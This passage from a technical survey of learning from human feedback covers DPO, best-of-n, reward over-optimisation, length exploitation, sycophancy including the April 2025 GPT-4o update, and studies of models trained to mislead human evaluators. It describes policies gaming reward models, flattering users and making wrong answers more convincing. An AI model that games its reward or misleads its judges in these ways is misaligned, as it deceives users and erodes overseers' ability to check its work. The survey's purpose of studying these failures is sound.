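$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

with β at 0.02 and γ at 27.8. The model saw eight pretraining passages for every response it wrote, which doubled the training time. The mix recovered most of the losses without lowering labellers' preference much. It was not a complete cure. Without worked examples in the prompt, the SQuAD score was still 59.85, compared with 64.30 for GPT-3.

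A stronger KL penalty, a seemingly simpler solution, did not restore the benchmark scores. The researchers tried it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 as the reference model and raising β as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably failed because training computes it only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly control what the model does with a reading-comprehension passage. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than those prompts.

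Labellers judged the version of InstructGPT with the mix. That version still made simple mistakes. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility.

### Removing the reward model

PPO, as OpenAI used it, needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts rewards. It also has to generate new text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under the usual assumptions, a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

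Their derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Z(x), the total used for rescaling, is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, and it cancels:

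$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward has disappeared from the right-hand side. What remains is the probability that a person prefers y⁺, written in terms of the best policy and the reference model. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

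$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss used to train an ordinary reward model, except that a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this way of scoring responses.

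Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose that later in training the policy makes the preferred response five times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one a fifth as probable. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × (1.61 + 1.61), or 0.32, so the predicted probability is 0.58 and the loss is 0.54.

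Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the wrong choice. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.42; had the policy moved the same distance in the wrong direction, it would have risen to 0.58. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore have less and less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text degenerated.

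The derivation does not restrict which preferences the policy can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of such equivalent rewards contains exactly one that fits the form β ln(π/ρ), provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

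"Direct Preference Optimization" tested its method, DPO, on models of up to six billion parameters. For positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO received the true reward directly. Both methods have the same optimal policy, so this result reflects how close each gets to it. For Reddit summaries, the paper reused the 2020 comparisons and used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the sampling error is about six points either way, so DPO's lead is probably real but modest.

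### What fresh samples provide

DPO saves work by learning only from pairs of responses that people have already labelled. It cannot learn from a prompt without such a pair, whereas InstructGPT's training used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. Kreutzer and colleagues faced the same limit in 2018 when they trained directly on rated translations.

The loss also allows the policy to drift. It depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it stays the same if training makes both responses ten times less probable. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. A PPO run would sample those responses and score them, though perhaps wrongly, whereas the basic form of DPO does neither. A developer can reduce the risk by sampling from the trained policy, having people compare the new responses and training again, but that restores some of the work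 that DPO was meant to avoid.

Rafailov and colleagues found some early evidence that DPO loses little by going without the samples that PPO trains on. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time. They left open whether this would hold more generally, how over-optimisation appears when there is no explicit reward, and whether DPO would work on much larger models.

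Parts of the early recipe have lasted. Lambert's 2025 account still puts supervised fine-tuning first, Raghavendra and colleagues used DPO that year, and in 2026 Step 3.5 Flash still relied on a model's judgement for tasks without checkable answers.

### New ability or better use of an old one

When labellers prefer a trained model's answers, the model may have learned to do something new, or it may more often do what it could already do. The difference shows up when a model gets many attempts. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

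$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. Training that raises that success rate to 50 per cent greatly helps a user who asks once, but it barely changes the chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 5 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these figures to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent. With 200 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would never solve the second.

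Much of the evidence suggests that learned feedback helps a model make better use of abilities it already has. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the better prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time instead of 85, so prompting closed part of the gap without any training. GPT-3 could also follow instructions in French with a careful enough prompt. InstructGPT answered a question about a piece of code in plain sentences. GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time, and otherwise did things like inventing multiple-choice options.

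WebGPT offers a more direct test of whether a learned reward teaches a model new abilities or selects from what it can already do. A reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the imitation model, and these beat the same model's single answers 68 per cent of the time. The imitation model could therefore already produce the better answers. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model gained less, and it added little when combined with selection. Nakano and colleagues suggest that it had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from. GPT-3 did have to learn the browsing commands, which it had never seen, but it learned them from demonstrations, not from the reward.

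*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) put forward the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, with varied questions but a consistent style of answer. According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges rated the fine-tuned model's responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases.

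That is a striking figure for 1,000 examples, but judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 per cent. The two models also had different pretraining, so the gap between them does not measure what feedback adds. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that simple methods can achieve some degree of alignment, and leave open how much of it is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague. Its supporters make different claims, pointing out that a model can adapt with few examples, with changes to few parameters, or with a good prompt alone. Its critics can choose their own meaning for "knowledge" or "capabilities".

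### The dispute over reinforcement learning's reach

Since 2025, the dispute has been sharpest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. They reported that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training. Results were similar across six popular algorithms. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could add new patterns of reasoning. This fits with WebGPT, which also learned its new skill from examples.

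*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion in its title, at least for training with a curriculum, which means giving the model tasks in a planned order. Order could plausibly matter because a model that solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts will practically never earn a reward for it. If training on easier problems first makes the necessary steps more common, the model may solve the hard problem often enough for training to reinforce the solution.

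Part of the disagreement is over how many attempts to allow a base model before concluding that it cannot solve a problem. Any limit is a choice, because no string of tokens is strictly impossible for a language model. A solution that appears once in 100 samples is an existing ability by most standards, but one that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear is new for any practical purpose, even if training only made an already possible output more likely.

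These results may not carry over to learned feedback. In mathematics, a known answer can be used to pick out the one correct attempt among 200. If a model writes one excellent story in 200, somebody has to find it, and a reward model may pick the wrong one. Narrowing also does a different kind of harm in writing. Losing an unusual route to a correct answer matters little if another route remains, but a model that always writes the same kind of story has lost variety that readers may want. No experiment described here has tested what a base model can produce in open-ended writing by having people judge hundreds of attempts per prompt. Such a test would be expensive because it requires so much human judgment, which reward models are meant to reduce.

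## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

In the 2020 summarisation experiments, readers came to like the summaries less as optimisation continued, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. A policy can score well but write badly for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict what people prefer, as it did in 2020, or it may predict their preferences correctly when the people themselves misjudge the outputs. The second may have happened in 2019, when labellers favoured copied sentences.

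More labels help a reward model predict labellers' preferences more accurately, but they don't correct the labellers' own mistakes. Suppose labellers prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer's score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An estimate of this difference from a hundred labels could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. A million labels would make the estimate almost exact, but the policy would still learn to flatter.

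### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the decline in detail requires people to evaluate policies at many stages of optimisation, and each evaluation takes many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this labelling by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

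They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. Both times the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The starting policy scores zero, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The values of a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the reward model, except that for reinforcement learning a single a fitted every size. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

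The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\, e^{a/b - 1}$$

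and the gain disappears at e, or about 2.7, times the peak distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and the policy is back where it started at a divergence of about 55.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence with the formula from 2020, ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). The table uses the best-of-n curve with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

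| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, sixteen samples give nine-tenths of the possible gain, and taking more than about 150 does harm. The last two rows correspond to a test in which the researchers chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt. The curve predicted the new results well. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

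The divergence formula assumes that no two samples tie, but a language model can write the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound, which can be far too high. If a model writes only a warm reply or a curt one, each half the time, and the warm reply scores higher, the best of 16 is warm unless all 16 are curt. The true divergence is then just under ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.001.

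### What moved the peak

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation, and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score rather than against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

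Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence from the initial policy. It only made the policy settle closer to where it started, much as stopping training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The 2019 work was more favourable to the penalty, since policies trained without it wrote gibberish, but the two findings are compatible if those policies had moved too far from the initial policy.

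### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not cause a decline in quality. Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, quality then accounts for four-fifths of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean, so a response that scores 5 above average is 4 better in quality, and one that scores 10 above average is 8 better. The score overstates how good these responses are, but average quality still rises with the score.

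Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the labelled text. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer was better in every labelled pair, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and a policy can then produce answers longer than anyone wants. They attribute most of b to failures of this kind. They cite Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

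Using a synthetic judge, the gold model, allowed measurements that would have been too expensive with people. It can show how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels, but not whether that source was right. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the small reward model clearly mispredicted its score, giving it 0.90 when the gold model gave it −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge, although most readers would disagree that it was a better answer.

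Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers. Because it had the same GPT-3 design as the small models, they may have shared errors that people would not make, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented way for a policy to exploit a reward model. In 2020 the reward model had exaggerated labellers' preference for longer summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length alone. They used three sets of comparisons: one from WebGPT, one built from votes on technical questions at Stack Exchange, and RLCD, which contains conversations in which a model wrote one good and one deliberately worse reply.

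PPO lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Improvement within the groups accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit. The rest of the gain came from longer answers.

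They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length L:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Policies trained with length as the reward beat the supervised model in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack Exchange and 64 per cent on RLCD. With the learned rewards, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 per cent. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer WebGPT answers than training on length did, yet those answers won only 48 per cent of the time. Training on length without the KL penalty also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer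 answers.

Several corrections shortened the answers but had some drawbacks. Each table cell gives the answers' average length in tokens, then how often they beat answers from standard PPO.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, – | 257, – | 94, – |
| Rewards rescaled by their running average and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
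| KL penalty tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Deduction for length | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed most of the extra length with almost no loss of judged quality, but no correction worked as well on all three datasets. If the judges favoured long answers, the table overstates how much quality was lost by shortening them.

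Correcting the reward model directly only partly worked. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little except length. Augmenting the training data worked better, roughly halving the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 while leaving accuracy at 62.5 per cent.

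### More labels and fresher labels

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and that additional data helped from there on. They could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their argument treats training as picking the best of many random draws. With M comparisons, labellers see at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. If K is the permitted KL divergence, p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of true quality, the gain cannot exceed

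$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With p at 0.01 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 4.2, so collecting 500 times as many labels less than doubles the maximum gain. The formula also indicates how far a policy can usefully move. Doubling the labels extends the useful divergence by only ln 2, or about 0.7, so collecting more labels postpones the decline only slightly.

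The experiments support steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply between 600 and 300,000 labels, and recorded the highest gold score that much smaller reward models achieved. For the smallest one, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln M and 80.3 per cent for √M, so this test barely distinguishes the two logarithmic rules. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The judge was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

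The theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label in advance. Labelling the policy's newest outputs and retraining the reward model on them should help more. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect from their curve for reinforcement learning. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final score is

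$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

The extra term, b d ln k, is the benefit of fresh labels. Setting the slope to zero again shows that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds would raise the best possible gain from 1.36 to 5.4. After that peak, the score would fall as before. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the rounds are very short. Fresh labels also helped in the 2019 results with people, but the benefit was more modest, with labellers preferring summaries from the model trained with fresh labels about two-thirds of the time.

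Fresh labels can also miss some of the reward model's errors, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes. Samples from the optimised policy reveal outputs that the reward model overrates, because the policy now produces them often. But if the reward model wrongly gives low scores to short, correct answers, the policy stops writing them, and labellers never see the mistake. The paper proposes weighting the samples towards outputs that optimisation has made rare.

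### Several reward models at once

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose three models give a strange text scores of 4.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and give a sound one 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The strange text has the higher average, 1.57 against 1.10. Ranking the texts by their lowest score instead puts the sound one ahead, 1.0 to 0.2.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious ways of combining scores from several reward models have substantially reduced over-optimisation in experiments, particularly when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of models pretrained separately worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated over-optimisation, because all the members shared some faults. If every member has learned from the same comparisons that longer answers win,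 they will all score a long, empty answer too highly.

Disagreement within a group might also show which outputs people should label next, but the same paper reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) found this worked no better than choosing at random. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists related proposals, such as adding an uncertainty estimate to the score or merging several models into one.

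### Flattery in the comparisons

These remedies take people's choices as correct, which they may not be when people reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe instead of what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They looked for its source in existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

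Later work suggests that the bias in the comparisons is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and a reward model that learns to agree in those cases has not learned an error.

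A small bias in the data can still have a large effect on the trained policy, because training multiplies the odds of a response by e raised to its reward lead divided by β. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At that setting, a lead of only 0.05 for agreeable answers would multiply their odds by about 12 in the best policy under the penalty.

### Wrong answers that convince

Besides flattering a user's opinions, a policy might also learn to make its errors hard to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The team trained one version with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments and another with a general reward model fitted to users' choices between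 chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Its reward came from an automatic check, used in place of human judgement, of whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. These judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

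| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. With the specific reward, readers did worse than chance. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer at first and the other by the end, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness does not explain the result.

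The training behind these figures is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, since people did accept more wrong answers from these models, but they are not good evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

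### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clearer case is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

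OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The other changes concerned fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not say in either account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

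OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of approval that had helped train it.

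Restoring the old version solved the immediate problem. OpenAI also said it would add tests for flattery, treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to expert testers, and favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions. Its two accounts give no figures for what these measures achieved.

### What users write back

The buttons record whether a user approved but not why. Users also react in words. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such reactions in a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Of the 223 conversations they read closely, 77 contained feedback. The 101 instances were 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 31 complaints that the answer was wrong (18 of which said what to fix), and nine positive reactions.

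A language model then searched the whole collection and extracted about 174,000 examples of feedback. In the sample the researchers had read, only 58 of the 134 passages it extracted were real feedback by their count, though they considered many of the others debatable. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on about 8,400 responses that users had apparently praised. An annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons. The original models had not been trained to converse, so fine-tuning on almost any reasonable chatbot answers might have produced a similar gain.

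Written corrections could protect against flattery better than a thumbs-up, because "that's wrong" identifies a fault, while "thank you" may only show that the user was pleased. But users can misidentify faults, and a policy rewarded for avoiding complaints could learn to give in when users complain. The experiment with praised responses tested neither possibility.

### Help for judges

If people misjudge outputs, the remedy has to help them judge better. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help: splitting a task into parts, generating tests for a program, having a model criticise the output, and staging a debate between models. They did not test any of these, and note that most earlier studies had not tried such help on subtle, misleading errors. In 2021, splitting books into passages and attaching quotations to answers had made labellers' work easier, but labellers could still be misled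 with either method.

An alternative to using judges is a detector that looks for signs of error in the model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues tried one, it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code, but was little better than guessing on their own trained model. The doubts about their training apply here too, but the result is still a reason not to test detectors only on faults that researchers have planted.

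Better judgements should help in principle. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for convincing a reward model, its accuracy improved, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. For tasks without a checkable answer, the nearest equivalent is careful judging, which takes time. The passages in their reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three. The people who had established the correct answers worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time limit, so they could not say how many errors more time would have prevented.

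## Written criticism, rubrics and model judges, 2022–2026

A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit of information, however much the labeller noticed while reading. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called for less ambiguous questions. In 2022, researchers began to collect reasons as well as choices, first as written criticism from people and later as lists of criteria that a language model applied.

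### A hundred written critiques

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues turned written criticism into training examples. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a critique of each summary. InstructGPT then used the post, summary and critique to write 20 revisions of each summary. Another model converted the critique and revisions into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers kept the revision whose vector was most similar to the critique's, because critiques often describe what a better summary would contain. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

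On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on revisions to those of Reddit users 51 per cent of the time. The figure was 19 per cent for untuned GPT-3 and 35 per cent for InstructGPT. GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's uncorrected summaries reached 44 per cent, so most of the gain over untuned GPT-3 came from training on a hundred decent summaries. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the model trained on revisions to the one trained on uncorrected summaries 57 per cent of the time, with a standard error of five points, so chance could explain its lead.

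The revisions are better evidence that criticism helped. Evaluators preferred them to the original summaries 67 per cent of the time (±3), and 72 per cent of them incorporated at least one point from the critique. When InstructGPT revised its summaries without seeing the critique, only 15 per cent of the revisions incorporated any of its points.

The method needs a model that can act on criticism. The researchers tested this by asking models to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, while the next largest did so 8.7 per cent of the time.

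A year later, for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the team hired annotators to cover 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator described the most important fault in one summary, chose the better of two others and wrote an ideal summary. Evaluators preferred these ideal summaries to the ones Reddit users had written 72 per cent of the time, which made them a much harder standard to match.

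With many different people writing the critiques, the 2022 selection rule did no better than picking a revision at random. The team instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and scored the revision by the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Revisions with the highest average score over five wordings of the question beat randomly chosen ones 56 per cent of the time (±3). Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65 per cent.

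Fine-tuning on the selected revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries at every data size tested. The best system used both critiques and comparisons, and it outperformed systems that used only one. A model trained on revisions generated 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the annotators' choices was used to select one. Evaluators preferred the selected summary to the annotators' ideal summary 50.8 per cent of the time.

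### Scoring each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept reinforcement learning but asked people to mark the faults in each answer. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a paragraph, using supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and missing information. Three reward models were trained to detect these faults, the first scoring each part of a sentence, the second each sentence and the third the whole answer.

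Suppose a user asks a model whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, and its second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature. With the researchers' weights, the first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the false claim. The second earns 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy, and the whole answer might earn another 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model would give the answer a single score at the end, so the model would need many samples to learn which sentence was at fault.

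Workers took about six minutes to mark the faults in one answer, the same as to compare four answers to a question, and about 15 minutes to write a good answer. Reward models also learned more easily from the narrower questions. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, while a reward model for overall preference picked the preferred answer 57.2 per cent of the time.

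On 200 test questions, the policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than one trained on overall preferences, and its answers were more complete. When workers compared the two policies' answers for overall quality, the first policy won 61 comparisons and lost 49, with the rest tied. That difference could easily be chance, so the result does not establish that training on marked errors improves overall quality.

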